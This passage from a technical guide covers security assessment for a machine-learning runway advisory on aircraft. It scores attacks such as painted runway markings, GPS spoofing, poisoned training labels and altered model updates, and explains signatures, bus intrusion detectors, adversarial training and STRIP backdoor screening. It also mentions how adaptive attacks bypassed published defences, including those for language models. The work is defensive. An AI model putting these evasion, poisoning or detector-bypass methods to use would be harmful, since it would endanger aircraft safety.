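The more severe an attack's effect, the more difficult the attack has to be. The thresholds below are illustrative, but the names of the protection levels come from ASTM.

| Severity | Minimum score (illustrative) | Protection | SAL of measures (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None | None required | 0 |
| Major | 10 | Moderate | 1 |
| Hazardous | 16 | High | 2 |
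| Catastrophic | 22 | Very high | 3 |

The painted number scores 7 against a required 10, so version A needs a further measure. The altered model file scores 15 and passes. The false GPS signal scores 8, so version B needs a measure too.

The Italian directive provides a way to check whether this result depends on the scoring method. It combines the attacker's capability with the system's exposure. Each is a sum of attributes, such as the attacker's experience or the presence of known weaknesses, with every attribute divided by its maximum:

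A = a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + … + aₙ/xₙ

Here aᵢ is the value the assessor gives to attribute i, and xᵢ is the highest value it can take. If an attacker able to spoof GPS scores 3 out of 5 for experience, 2 for knowledge of the system and 3 for equipment, the capability is 1.6 out of 3, or 53%. Suppose version B's exposure is 2.2 out of 3, or 73%. If the range is divided into five equal grades, capability is medium and exposure is high. Under the directive's matrix, an attack with those grades is "likely". A measure that reduced exposure to low would lower the likelihood two levels, to "remote".

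Under both methods, version B has a serious weakness, and correcting it improves the assessment. The directive treats the attacker's capability as stable, so designers reduce the risk mainly by reducing exposure.

### Choosing measures and assigning a SAL

A measure counts toward the score only if it makes an attack harder or its effect less severe. Committee members agreed in June 2025 that security logging helps investigators after an event but does not prevent one. A record of model updates in version C would therefore be useful but would not raise the score.

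For version A, ordinary software could check the width and markings of the surface as well as its number. An attacker would then have to make a taxiway look convincingly like a runway, which would raise the execution score from 0 to 4 and the total to 11.

For version B, the designers could have the network read the image without the position data. Ordinary software would then compare the result with the position and map. If these disagreed, it would show the crew that no advice was available. A false position alone would therefore cause a visible loss of advice, which is minor. To produce a false "correct runway" message, an attacker would also have to deceive the camera, and the combined attack scores 0 + 7 + 4 = 11. The same check makes the painted number less useful to an attacker, because the position would show that the aircraft was approaching a taxiway.

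For version C, the aircraft could check a digital signature on each update before installing it. SAE's *ARINC 835-2 Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025) describes methods for this. The displays could also accept only a short list of alerts from the advisory and limit how often each appears.

Each technical measure that the applicant relies on then gets a security assurance level (SAL), from 0 to 3. The SAL determines how thoroughly the developer must show that the measure works and resists attack. Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security* warns against confusing the SAL with the development assurance level (DAL), which comes from the safety assessment. In this example, the SAL depends on the severity of the worst effect the measure protects against. The comparison in version B gets SAL 1 because it protects against a major effect. The signature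 check in version C gets SAL 2 because it also protects the displays from a hazardous effect.

The system designers must pass the SAL and security requirements to the software and hardware developers. Blecken and colleagues count 39 security assurance objectives in ED-203A, of which 32 apply to individual software or hardware items. Some extend ordinary development work, such as defining requirements and testing them. Others, including searching for vulnerabilities, have no equivalent in DO-178C. A developer therefore cannot satisfy the SAL just by showing that the software meets its DAL.

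### The three versions compared

The scores below give preparation, window and execution in that order. Version B's first design feeds the image and position to one network. Version C's first design already includes version B's comparison, but its updates are unsigned and there are no limits on its display messages.

| Version and interfaces | Threat scenario | Severity and minimum score | First rating | Result | Required measures | Rating with measures |
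|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: camera, own controls and display, USB port | False number painted on a taxiway | Major, 10 | 0 + 7 + 0 = 7 | Unacceptable | Check several runway features, SAL 1 | 11 |
| A | Altered model file on a USB device | Major, 10 | 4 + 7 + 4 = 15 | Acceptable | Airline keeps the loading computer offline and locked away | 15 |
| B: as A, plus position, heading and speed buses | False GPS position | Major, 10 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | Unacceptable | Compare position with a separate image result, SAL 1 | 11 |
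| B | Altered airport map | Major, 10 | 4 + 7 + 0 = 11 | Acceptable | Same comparison and control of loading | 15 |
| C: camera, USB port and B's buses, plus display bus, clearance link and update link | False clearance naming another runway | Major, 10 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | Unacceptable | Crew confirm the runway by voice | 11 |
| C | Altered model sent over the update link | Major, 10 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | Unacceptable | Check a digital signature on the aircraft, SAL 2 | 18 |
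| C | Hostile update takes over the unit and sends false display messages | Hazardous, 16 | 7 + 0 + 7 = 14 | Unacceptable | Signature check and limits on display messages, both SAL 2 | 24 |

Version B has all of version A's interfaces, and an attacker can now cause wrong advice from outside the airfield. But its position data also gives the designers a way to detect the painted-number attack. Whether the link improves security overall depends on how the designers combine the inputs.

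Altering the map is easier than altering the model, because changing a runway's coordinates takes no knowledge of machine learning. With the comparison in place, an attacker would also have to deceive the camera, which raises execution to 4 and the total to 15. A committee member complained in June 2025 that current documents do not address databases adequately. The applicant should therefore explain explicitly how the map is protected instead of assuming that the rules for loading software cover it.

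In Version C, an attacker no longer has to enter a locked office to alter the model file, so the score for the same change falls from 15 to 8. The signature check raises the score to 18, because the attacker would also need confidential information about the manufacturer's release process and access to its restricted signing system.

The false clearance gets past version B's comparison because the image and the position both correctly show the aircraft approaching the runway named in the message, even though that runway is the wrong one. If the crew had to confirm the clearance by voice, an attacker would have to imitate the controller convincingly at the right moment. In the example, this raises the execution score from 4 to 7 and the total to 11.

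The hostile update is dangerous even if the runway advice stays correct. A file that exploited a flaw in the loading software could take control of the unit and send any data the wiring allowed. A signature check alone would raise the score from 14 to 21, which is enough for a threat with a hazardous effect. But one stolen signing key would defeat the check, and the Italian directive does not allow a single vulnerability to defeat all the countermeasures. With limits on the displays as well, an attacker would need confidential data from both manufacturers, and the score would reach 24.

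The assessor of version C also has to examine the displays, the communications unit and any system that relies on them. The display manufacturer may have assumed that every unit on its input bus was isolated from outside networks. The update link makes that assumption false, so the display's earlier assessment may no longer be valid, even though the display hasn't changed.

Several scores in the table exceed the minimum by only one point. If another assessor decided that a layperson could paint convincing runway features, the execution rating would fall from 4 to 0, and version A's score with measures would drop from 11 to 7. The applicant should therefore record the reason for each rating and show which results depend on a single judgement.

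### Evidence for the authority

When the measures are complete, the applicant tests them and rates the scenarios again. EASA expects analysis, reviews, inspections and robustness testing, with tests from an attacker's point of view where necessary. For version B, these tests would include giving the function false positions that agree with the map and checking that it withholds its advice. For version C, testers would try altered files, withdrawn versions and display messages outside the permitted list.

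The authority receives the plan, the final risk assessment, the test results and a summary that explains any departure from the plan. ASTM asks applicants to link each measure to its requirement and to document which other measures it depends on. If version B's comparison depends on the network reading the image without position data, the applicant has to provide evidence that position data cannot reach the network by another route.

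EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* also requires instructions for keeping the protections effective in service. For version A, the instructions would explain how the airline must store USB devices and control the loading computer. The score of 15 for an altered model file would have no basis without these instructions.

### Whether a model weakness is a vulnerability

ASTM defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in a system's procedures, design, implementation or controls that someone could exercise to cause a security event. A tendency to mistake a taxiway for a runway in low sun fits that definition, because an attacker could choose the time of day. It fits even though the developer followed every procedure and the code contains no error.

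EASA's AMC lets an applicant show either that the system has no identifiable vulnerabilities or that nobody can use them to cause an unacceptable effect. Only the second option is realistic for a trained neural network, which has so many possible inputs that some will almost certainly produce wrong answers. Developers can find and correct individual flaws in ordinary software, but retraining a neural network to correct one wrong answer may create others.

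ED-203A also calls for refutation, in which specialists look for vulnerabilities by working from attack scenarios instead of requirements. Blecken and colleagues describe refutation analysis as demonstrating the hypothesis that a design or implementation is free of vulnerabilities. For a neural network, that hypothesis is almost certainly false. Testers can instead challenge a narrower claim and report exactly where it fails. One such claim is that no painted pattern smaller than 20 metres makes version A accept a taxiway under specified lighting.

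The committee has not decided how to develop its guidance on refutation. In September 2025, one participant suggested an appendix to ED-203B, while another proposed taking the subject to a separate rulemaking committee to find an owner and discuss costs. Until there is agreed guidance, an applicant should agree on the limits of the claim with the authority before testing begins.

The applicant can record model weaknesses by type, such as low sun or partly hidden markings, rather than list every misread image. The applicant should assign the SAL to a separate check that limits the effect of these weaknesses, because the check can be ordinary software, which is easier to review than the model. Each new model needs its own tests, since its weaknesses may differ from those of the previous release.

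### Rating an attack that needs no intrusion

The rating method works well when an attacker has to break into something. Someone who paints a taxiway or waits for low sun does not enter the computer system. The low score is partly reasonable because the attack is easy to carry out, but it may not reflect the effort needed to find a pattern that works on this particular model.

Suppose an expert spends months testing patterns on a second-hand version A unit. The first attack might score 4 for preparation, 7 for access to the airfield and 7 for execution, a total of 18. If the expert then publishes the pattern, anyone with paint can copy it, and the score falls to 7. The assessor should rate the repeated attack, because every aircraft with the same model would be exposed to it.

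The assessor must also decide whether the method covers the attack. Paint probably falls outside the definition of IUEI, but the table includes it because EASA's machine-learning objectives cover evasion. An applicant who left it out would find no unacceptable risk in version A, even though the aircraft and the airfield would be the same.

ASTM's definition of a threat source includes a situation that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. For example, an old runway number still visible on a closed surface could mislead version A without any attacker. The safety team should assess that event as an ordinary hazard, and the security assessor can use the same test results to judge what someone could do deliberately.

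The crew may not provide an independent check in these scenarios, because a painted number that deceives the camera could also mislead a pilot, especially at an unfamiliar airport. The assumed major grade therefore depends on the crew noticing other features, such as the width of the surface or the colour of its lights.

### Counting training data outside the aircraft

The training data never cross the aircraft's perimeter, but they shape the finished model, which does. An assessor could treat the developer's computers as part of the security environment and assume that the company protects them under Part-IS. This keeps the aircraft assessment manageable, but a poisoned data set then receives no score.

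The alternative is to count the training set as an asset and draw an attack path from each supplier of data to the released model. AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Supply Chain Recommendations Report* supports this approach, since the association argues that design data need the same protection as data loaded into an aircraft. The approach is also practical, because Dmitriev and colleagues find that DO-178C's rules for identifying versions and controlling changes can apply to any kind of data, although very large data sets may need special care.

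Suppose an employee of a labelling company marks pictures of one taxiway as a runway. In the illustrative method, knowledge of the labelling instructions scores 4, access to the company's system scores 7 and the change itself scores 0. The total of 11 is just high enough to be acceptable for a major effect. If version B's developer labels images automatically from recorded GPS positions, an attacker might corrupt the labels with a transmitter near the airport, without entering the developer's computers. That attack scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, which is unacceptable.

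Version C's signature check would not improve either score, because the manufacturer would sign the poisoned model as genuine. The developer would have to protect or check the data before training, for example by comparing automatic labels with a source that does not use GPS.

Assigning a SAL to a training set is harder, because ED-203A applies its assurance objectives to the aircraft, its systems and their items, and a training set is none of these. The applicant could give a SAL to the software that checks labels and use contracts and audits to control the people who produce the labels. EASA expected standards work, including that of the committee responsible for ED-203A, to help complete its machine learning guidance. The committee's June 2026 agenda lists four subgroups, none devoted to machine learning, so applicants will probably have to settle this point project by project for some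 time.

### If crews have no other check

A false "correct runway" message is graded major on the assumption that the crew can see the surface ahead. If an airline starts using the advisory in fog, or crews gradually stop making their own check because the function is usually right, a false message could lead directly to a landing on a taxiway. The safety team would then have to raise the grade to at least hazardous, and perhaps to catastrophic if other aircraft might be on the taxiway.

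The attacks would be no easier than before, but the minimum score would rise from 10 to 16.

| Scenario, with the measures already chosen | Versions | Score | With a crew check (10) | Without a crew check (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted runway features | A | 11 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Altered model file, unsigned | A, B | 15 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| False GPS position and painted features | B, C | 11 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
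| False clearance and imitated voice message | C | 11 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Altered model update, signature required | C | 18 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Some of the new failures are easy to fix. If versions A and B also checked signatures, an altered model file would score 18 in all three versions. The measures against painted features, false positions and false clearances would need much more work, and their SAL would rise from 1 to 2. Better security measures would not remove EASA's current bar on machine learning at DAL B, the level that a hazardous effect requires on an airliner.

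Skaves describes an assessment with a stronger basis for giving the crew credit. For flight plans sent over ACARS, the assessors gave credit because the crew reviewed each plan before loading it and used charts to follow the route. Controllers could also watch the aircraft on radar, independently of its navigation system. Version B's crew would have little comparable help in fog, although a controller with suitable radar might still notice the error.

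The applicant can limit the advisory to approaches where the crew can see the runway and put that restriction in the flight manual. The airline then has to train crews to keep making their own check, and the manufacturer needs some way to find out whether they do. For version A or B on a small aeroplane, whether the applicant can stop after ASTM's preliminary assessment also depends on the assumption that crews make this check.

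## Choosing, testing and maintaining protections

If the crew have no other way to check the runway advisory, technical measures must stop nearly every attack that would falsify its advice. No single measure can do that, because each protects only part of the path from the attacker to the cockpit display.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost, delay and retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive-only wiring or one-way hardware | Anything the advisory might send to the avionics | False data coming in | Cheap on ARINC 429, but rules out replies |
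| Filtering gateway | Unlisted messages, impossible values, floods | False values that look normal | A new certified unit and a short delay |
| Message authentication | Messages from an impostor on the bus | False values from the genuine unit | Both ends must change |
| Cross-check against an independent sensor | Large errors from any cause | Small errors, and errors both sensors share | Some false disagreements |
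| Signed models and maps | Changes made after signing | Earlier poisoning, stolen keys | Key management for the life of the fleet |
| Limits on what the advisory may send | Floods and false flight information | A wrong alert of a permitted kind | Changes to the displays |
| Visible shutdown | Continued use of suspect advice | Errors that nothing detects | Little equipment, but attackers can trigger it |

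### One-way links, gateways and output limits

On ARINC 429, an installer can make version B receive-only by leaving its transmitters unconnected. This costs almost nothing, and no software fault can undo it. On a two-way network such as AFDX, designers can add a data diode, which has a light source on one side and only a light detector on the other. Both measures protect the avionics from the advisory, but a spoofed position can still reach the advisory because it travels in the permitted direction. A receive-only unit also cannot acknowledge a file or report its faults to the central maintenance system, so mechanics have to collect its records by hand.

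Version C has to send alerts, so it needs a filter. A gateway between the advisory and the displays could pass a short list of alert codes, allow one change per second and discard everything else. If the gateway reads each word in full before forwarding it, it adds a delay of at least 0.36 milliseconds on a fast ARINC 429 bus and up to 3 milliseconds on a slow one. This delay is acceptable for runway advice. The larger drawback is that the gateway needs its own development assurance and could block every alert if it failed.

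A filter that checks messages one at a time would not have stopped the false terrain warnings described earlier. Trask and colleagues found that a single bit in an ordinary message controls the warning, and they replayed genuine recorded messages every 100 milliseconds. A better protection would be a display that lets the pilot leave the terrain page after acknowledging a warning. For version C, the display should likewise control how much space an alert takes and how long it stays, because the advisory unit may be the one under attack.

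### Why authentication is hard to add to older buses

Trask and colleagues consider adding encryption or authentication to ARINC 429 in either software or hardware. A software version would delay messages, which could affect safety. A hardware version would avoid the delay but require physical changes to every bus in service, which they judge prohibitively expensive.

The 19-bit data field adds to the difficulty because a 64-bit authentication code would need four extra words. A one-word latitude message would become five words, so the bus would carry five times as much traffic. The extra words would take about 1.4 milliseconds to send on a fast bus and up to 12 on a slow one. Using one code for a group of eight words would add only 50% to the traffic, but the receiver could not verify any of the eight until the whole group had arrived.

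The code would also have to cover a counter or a timestamp. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine terrain warning with its valid code and replay both later.

The aircraft manufacturer cannot protect clearances sent as text on its own, because the controllers' systems must use the same scheme. Until the FAA carries out the plan GAO recommended for this, version C relies on the crew to confirm the runway by voice.

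### Cross-checks, signatures and shutdown

A cross-check works even when the genuine unit sends a false value, but its designers have to choose how much disagreement to allow. Suppose the sideways positions from version B's camera and satellite receiver normally differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the function withdraws its advice when they differ by more than 60 metres, a false disagreement will occur in about 0.006% of checks, or once in about 7,900 flight hours at two checks an hour. An attacker could still shift the position by 50 metres unnoticed. That threshold is adequate at an airport where the runway and taxiway are 180 metres apart, because only an error of more than 90 metres would confuse them. It would be inadequate where they are 100 metres apart, because an error of just over 50 metres would be enough.

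A digital signature protects models and maps on their way to the aircraft. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The aircraft recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature check does not stop someone from loading an old model that the manufacturer signed before discovering a weakness in it. The aircraft can refuse any version older than the one installed, but the airline then needs an authorised way to reinstall an earlier version when a new release is faulty.

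Shutting down the runway advisory needs particular care because its silence normally means all is well. A failed unit may be unable to report its failure, so the unit should send the display a regular message while it is working, and the display should show "no runway advice" when the messages stop. If the messages are due every half second and the notice appears after three are missed, an aircraft at 140 knots travels about 108 metres before the crew see it.

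### Detecting intruders on a bus

Preventive measures can fail without anyone noticing. For example, someone who steals a cryptographic key can send false messages that pass every check. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, give this as a reason to use intrusion detection alongside cryptography. An intrusion detector monitors traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic departs from its normal pattern. It can usually be added to an older bus without changes to the existing units.

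Two research groups have tested detectors on real bus hardware. Wool and Gilboa Markevich identified ARINC 429 transmitters by small differences in their voltages. Levy and colleagues built AnoMili for the military MIL-STD-1553 bus. It uses voltages to check for unknown devices when the aircraft starts and to check each sender, and it also checks the order and timing of messages.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
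|---|---|---|
| ARINC 429 voltages, one word at a time | 99.88% of words from a false transmitter (median) | 0.12% of genuine words (median) |
| ARINC 429 voltages, with a counter | Every replaced transmitter, within 50 milliseconds | None in the test |
| AnoMili, unknown device at start-up | All, including silent devices | None |
| AnoMili, voltage of each sender | At least 99.5% of impostors' signals | Up to 3% of genuine signals |
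| AnoMili, message patterns | All | None |
| AnoMili, message patterns, moved to a second test bench | All | Up to 2% of alarms |

The figures for AnoMili's sender check assume that Levy and colleagues reported fractions rather than percentages.

A false-alarm rate of 0.12% sounds low until it is converted into alarms per flight hour:

alarms per hour = false-alarm rate × words per second × 3,600

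A full ARINC 429 bus carries about 2,778 words a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.0012 per word produces about 12,000 false alarms per flight hour (0.0012 × 2,778 × 3,600). At the experiment's 610 words a second, the same rate produces about 2,600.

Wool and Gilboa Markevich therefore added a counter that rises by one for each suspicious word and falls by one for each normal word, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm only when the counter reaches a set threshold. Normal words offset scattered errors, while a false transmitter raises the counter almost continuously. With thresholds above 16, they saw no false alarms in 18,000 test runs.

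Those runs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be, because each used one of 18 sets of 1,968 words and differed from the others on that set only in its starting point. The test therefore contained about 35,000 distinct words, or 58 seconds of traffic. Zero false alarms in 58 seconds is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 190 an hour. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of recordings without a false alarm.

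The calculation behind the counter also assumes that errors on different words are independent. If a cold avionics bay changed the voltage of every word, the counter would reach a threshold of 20 in about 33 milliseconds. Wool and Gilboa Markevich say they have not yet tested the effects of temperature, supply voltage and time.

Their transmitters were test equipment and evaluation boards. Trask and colleagues later measured a real ground proximity warning unit, whose voltage rose more than five times as fast as that of their attack device. The difference is encouraging, but the public recordings contain only ten words from the warning unit and three from the attack device. An attacker could also choose a transmitter that more closely resembled the real unit.

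### What the detectors cannot see

AnoMili's message check uses each message's sender, receiver, length and arrival time, but not the values inside it. In one of the six simulated attacks, a compromised navigation unit sent a false location to a display. The check detected this mainly because the message contained an unusual number of data words. A false location in an ordinary message that arrived on time would probably have gone undetected.

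Checking the sender's voltage would not have revealed that attack either, because the navigation unit was using its own address. The same was true in four of the six scenarios. Levy and colleagues also built a hardware filter that stops a unit from using another unit's address. It blocked every such attempt with negligible delay, but it requires a change to each unit's transceiver and can't stop attacks in which a unit uses its own address.

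Voltages drift, so AnoMili keeps retraining its sender check on signals it has accepted as genuine. An attacker could use this retraining to gradually change which signals the detector treats as normal. Levy and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on a car's data bus. They rely on the start-up check to ensure that no malicious device is present, but that check cannot recognise a device that was already connected when the check was trained.

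Routine maintenance creates a similar problem on ARINC 429. When a mechanic replaces a failed unit, the voltage changes just as it would in an attack, so someone has to authorise the detector to learn the new unit's voltage. If a supplier's employee has tampered with the replacement, the detector will then accept the tampered unit as legitimate.

Detectors for radio data face a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Ngamboé and colleagues tested two neural networks for ground stations on ADS-B reports that an attacker altered gradually. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of attacks detected (R):

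F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The higher-scoring network reached 98.9% but took 7.26 seconds, during which an aircraft on approach at 140 knots covers about 520 metres. The faster one took 2.1 seconds and scored 94.3%. Earlier detectors had scored between 88.6% and 94% on one type of attack, a slow drift in reported speed. Ground stations were chosen partly because avionics have less computing power.

An F1 score does not indicate how many of a detector's alarms will be false in service, because attacks are much rarer in service than in a test set. Suppose a detector flags 99% of altered tracks and 1% of genuine ones. If one track in 100,000 is altered, the detector will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack it finds.

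For now, voltage detection is more useful on the ground than in flight. Wool and Gilboa Markevich propose running it during pre-flight checks, when a mechanic can inspect the wiring and a false alarm would only delay the flight. In flight, a pilot could do little about a bus voltage warning except switch off the advisory.

### Hardening the model

None of these measures makes the neural network itself harder to deceive. The usual way to do that is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. In the notation used earlier for evasion, with θ for the network's parameters and L for the size of its error, the developer looks for

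the θ that minimises the average of [ max L( f(x + d; θ), y ), over all d with |dᵢ| ≤ κᵢ ]

The inner step finds the most harmful change within the bound, and the outer step adjusts the network to resist it. If finding each change takes ten iterations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

The benefit of adversarial training depends on the attacks the developer tried and on the limit set on how much those attacks could change the input. In drone simulations by Zongo and colleagues, adversarial training made near collisions under heavy attack much rarer but did not eliminate them. A network trained against faint changes to every pixel may gain no protection against a painted runway number.

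Another approach is to reject unusual inputs before the network acts on them. This catches many accidental problems, but an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that deceives both it and the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used such inputs to defeat all ten published detectors they tested.

Later defences also failed against attacks designed to defeat them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame thirteen defences, although most of the inventors had already tried to test theirs against informed attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. Language models are a different technology, but the same lesson applies to testing: success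 against an attacker who does not know the defence is little evidence that it will stop one who does. An attacker can learn a good deal about a defence from a second-hand unit.

### Screening for hidden triggers

EASA names STRIP as one way to test a model for poisoning before it enters service. The technique, described in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), blends a suspect image with many ordinary ones and records the network's output for each blend. The outputs for a normal image vary because the blending hides important features. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network keeps producing the output the attacker chose.

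STRIP measures this variation as entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the network gives to answer k. If the network splits its probability evenly between "runway" and "taxiway", H is 1 bit. If it gives 99% to one and 1% to the other, H is 0.08 bits. An image is suspicious if its average entropy across the blends is very low.

In the original experiments, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images when set to reject 1% of clean ones. On a three-minute approach at 30 images a second, that setting would reject about 54 clean images, so the designers would have to combine results from many images. If STRIP used 100 blends per image, the network would also have to run 100 extra times for each image.

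STRIP examines inputs, so it may miss a backdoor before service if testers do not know the trigger and never show it to the network. Testers can also run STRIP on the training images, which would contain examples of the trigger if an attacker had poisoned them, but this will not help if the attacker altered the finished model file instead. STRIP is also weaker against triggers that work only on certain kinds of image, such as images of one airport.

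In Version B, if one network takes both image and position as input, blending the images would leave the position unchanged. A network with a trigger hidden in the position and a sound network that relied heavily on position would both keep giving the same answer. The test could not distinguish the two, which is another reason to keep the position out of the network.

### Mathematical proofs of robustness

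A formal proof covers every change within a stated bound, including those no tester has thought of. One common method tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose an input x lies between 2 and 3, one part of the network computes u = x, another computes v = x − 1, and the output is u − v. The ranges are 2 to 3 for u and 1 to 2 for v, so the method gives an output range of 0 to 2. But the output is always 1, because u and v rise and fall together. If the function warned the crew only when the output exceeded 0.5, the method could not prove that the warning would always be given, even though it would be.

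More precise methods keep track of such relationships but need much more computation, and the difficulty grows with network size. This helps explain why the runway proofs described earlier covered only very small changes in brightness. Proofs are more practical for networks that read a few numbers from a bus, where the assessor can set the bound from the input checks. Even a successful proof shows only that the answer stays the same near a particular input. If the network already mistakes that taxiway for a runway, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on nearby inputs.

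### Producing the evidence

The simplest security tests start from a written requirement. For version B's cross-check, the requirement might be: "If image and position disagree by more than 60 metres for two seconds, the display shows 'no runway advice' within one further second." Testers would try offsets of 59, 61 and 180 metres, sudden jumps, slow drifts, missing messages and old messages sent again. They would repeat the tests with the processor under its heaviest load, which could delay the check past its deadline.

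These tests can only find failures of behaviour that someone thought to specify. Independent testers should therefore start from the attacker's goal, here a false "correct runway" message, and use any route they can find. They might leave the position alone and alter the map, or make the function treat the aircraft as not being on an approach, so that the comparison never starts. The applicant should give them the design documents and the model's parameters. Otherwise, the test result would depend on this information staying secret, and a single stolen file could expose it.

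Tests of the model have to include the installation, because attacks can be stronger or weaker in the real world than on a computer, as Woo and Lee found with cars. For the runway advisory, testers could first alter digital images, then put a screen in front of the camera, and finally fly approaches past large printed or painted shapes. The later stages include the windscreen, the lens, the image processing and the smoothing between frames. They are also expensive, so the applicant should use the digital tests to choose which attacks to fly.

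A passed test shows that certain people, with certain tools and limited time, did not defeat one version. Suppose two testers spend three weeks on version C and fail to get past its signature check. The applicant can report the time they spent and the routes they tried. The test does not establish how the unit would withstand six months of work or a method published next year, or how it would perform with a retrained model. The applicant also cannot infer from 300 failed attacks that the next attacker's chance of success is below 1%, because that attacker will not choose an attack at random from the same set.

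### Protections in airline service

Once the aircraft is in service, many of its protections depend on the airline. The standard for this stage is ED-204A (DO-355A), the 2020 revision of ED-204. It covers the handling of aircraft software, access to network ports, ground equipment such as maintenance laptops, digital certificates, security incidents and staff training. In the United States, an airline that operates an aircraft with security special conditions generally needs FAA authorisation for an aircraft network security program, which sets out how the airline will follow the manufacturer's security instructions.

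For version A, the program would also cover what staff do when a USB device goes missing. Version C adds certificates that expire and keys that the manufacturer may have to withdraw. An aircraft parked for a year could return to service with expired certificates and reject a legitimate update. The program needs a procedure for this case, or mechanics will look for a way around the certificate check.

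Some weaknesses come from neglect. In 2020, GAO listed unpatched commercial software, insecure supply chains, malicious uploads and outdated systems on older aeroplanes among the possible weak points of avionics. A gateway or tablet interface built on commercial software will need updates throughout its life, and each update may require new certification work.

Investigators can use logs to tell an attack from a fault, but designers have to decide what to keep. During a three-minute approach, a full ARINC 429 bus carries about 2 megabytes of traffic, while a camera taking 30 one-megapixel images a second produces about 16 gigabytes of uncompressed images. Keeping one image a second reduces that to 540 megabytes, which should be enough to show what was in front of the aircraft when the image and position disagreed.

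The records also help check that the design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests doing this through candidate certification maintenance requirements, a process for deciding which scheduled tasks a certified design depends on. Under the cross-check assumptions above, a fleet flying 3 million hours a year should produce about 380 false disagreements in that time, spread over many airports. Twenty in one month at a single airport would justify an investigation, even if each crew had treated theirs as a minor fault.

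Airlines need to send their reports to the manufacturer for such a pattern to be found, because each airline may see only one or two events. Mechanics should save the logs before resetting or replacing anything, and should keep the suspect unit. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) lists detecting security events and reporting them externally among the tasks that Part-IS requires of design organisations. If a reported problem makes the aircraft unsafe, the ordinary airworthiness process applies. The authority agrees on a correction and a deadline, and makes them mandatory through an airworthiness directive.

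### Retraining, new links and cheaper attacks

Because a retrained model may have different weaknesses, the developer should keep every attack that worked on earlier versions and test the new model against all of them. A retrained model could have a lower average error rate, 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 1,000, and still misread nine of the 200 stored attack images where the old model misread four. The cross-check also needs new measurements, because its 60-metre threshold was based on an assumed spread of camera errors.

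A new link can invalidate an assessment even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if a later modification gives the navigation unit a wireless port, more people could affect version B. The airline's program should require someone to compare every such modification with the original inventory.

EASA warns that machine-learning protections may degrade faster than those of ordinary avionics. A neural network that resists every attack known this year may fail against a method published next year, and correcting it means retraining and testing the network, then reloading it across a whole fleet. Leaving out a physical connection, by contrast, will give the same protection in twenty years as it does today. It is therefore sensible to put the most important protections outside the model and to set a date for reviewing the model's own test results.

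As of late 2026, AI systems can find flaws in ordinary software and help to exploit them with much less expert labour than a few years ago. Many security assessments assume that an attack is difficult because it needs a team of specialists, and that assumption may no longer hold.

In the illustrative scores for version C, with a signature check and display limits, the hostile update scored 10 for preparation, 7 for window and 7 for execution, a total of 24 against a minimum of 16. If AI tools let a skilled person do the expert's work, execution falls to 4 and the total to 21. If the same tools can also extract from a second-hand unit information that was once available only in confidential documents, preparation falls to 4 and the total to 15, which is no longer acceptable. The manufacturer could then split the signing key between two secure sites, which would raise the window score to 10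 and bring the total back above the minimum, to 18.

AI tools make little difference to the parts of a score that depend on physical access. An attacker still has to reach the signing system, enter the airfield or put a transmitter near the approach path. An assessor reviewing an old assessment should therefore look first at attacks rated difficult mainly because they required expertise or secret knowledge. Testers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before an attacker does, but this helps only if the manufacturer can correct and recertify the software in time.
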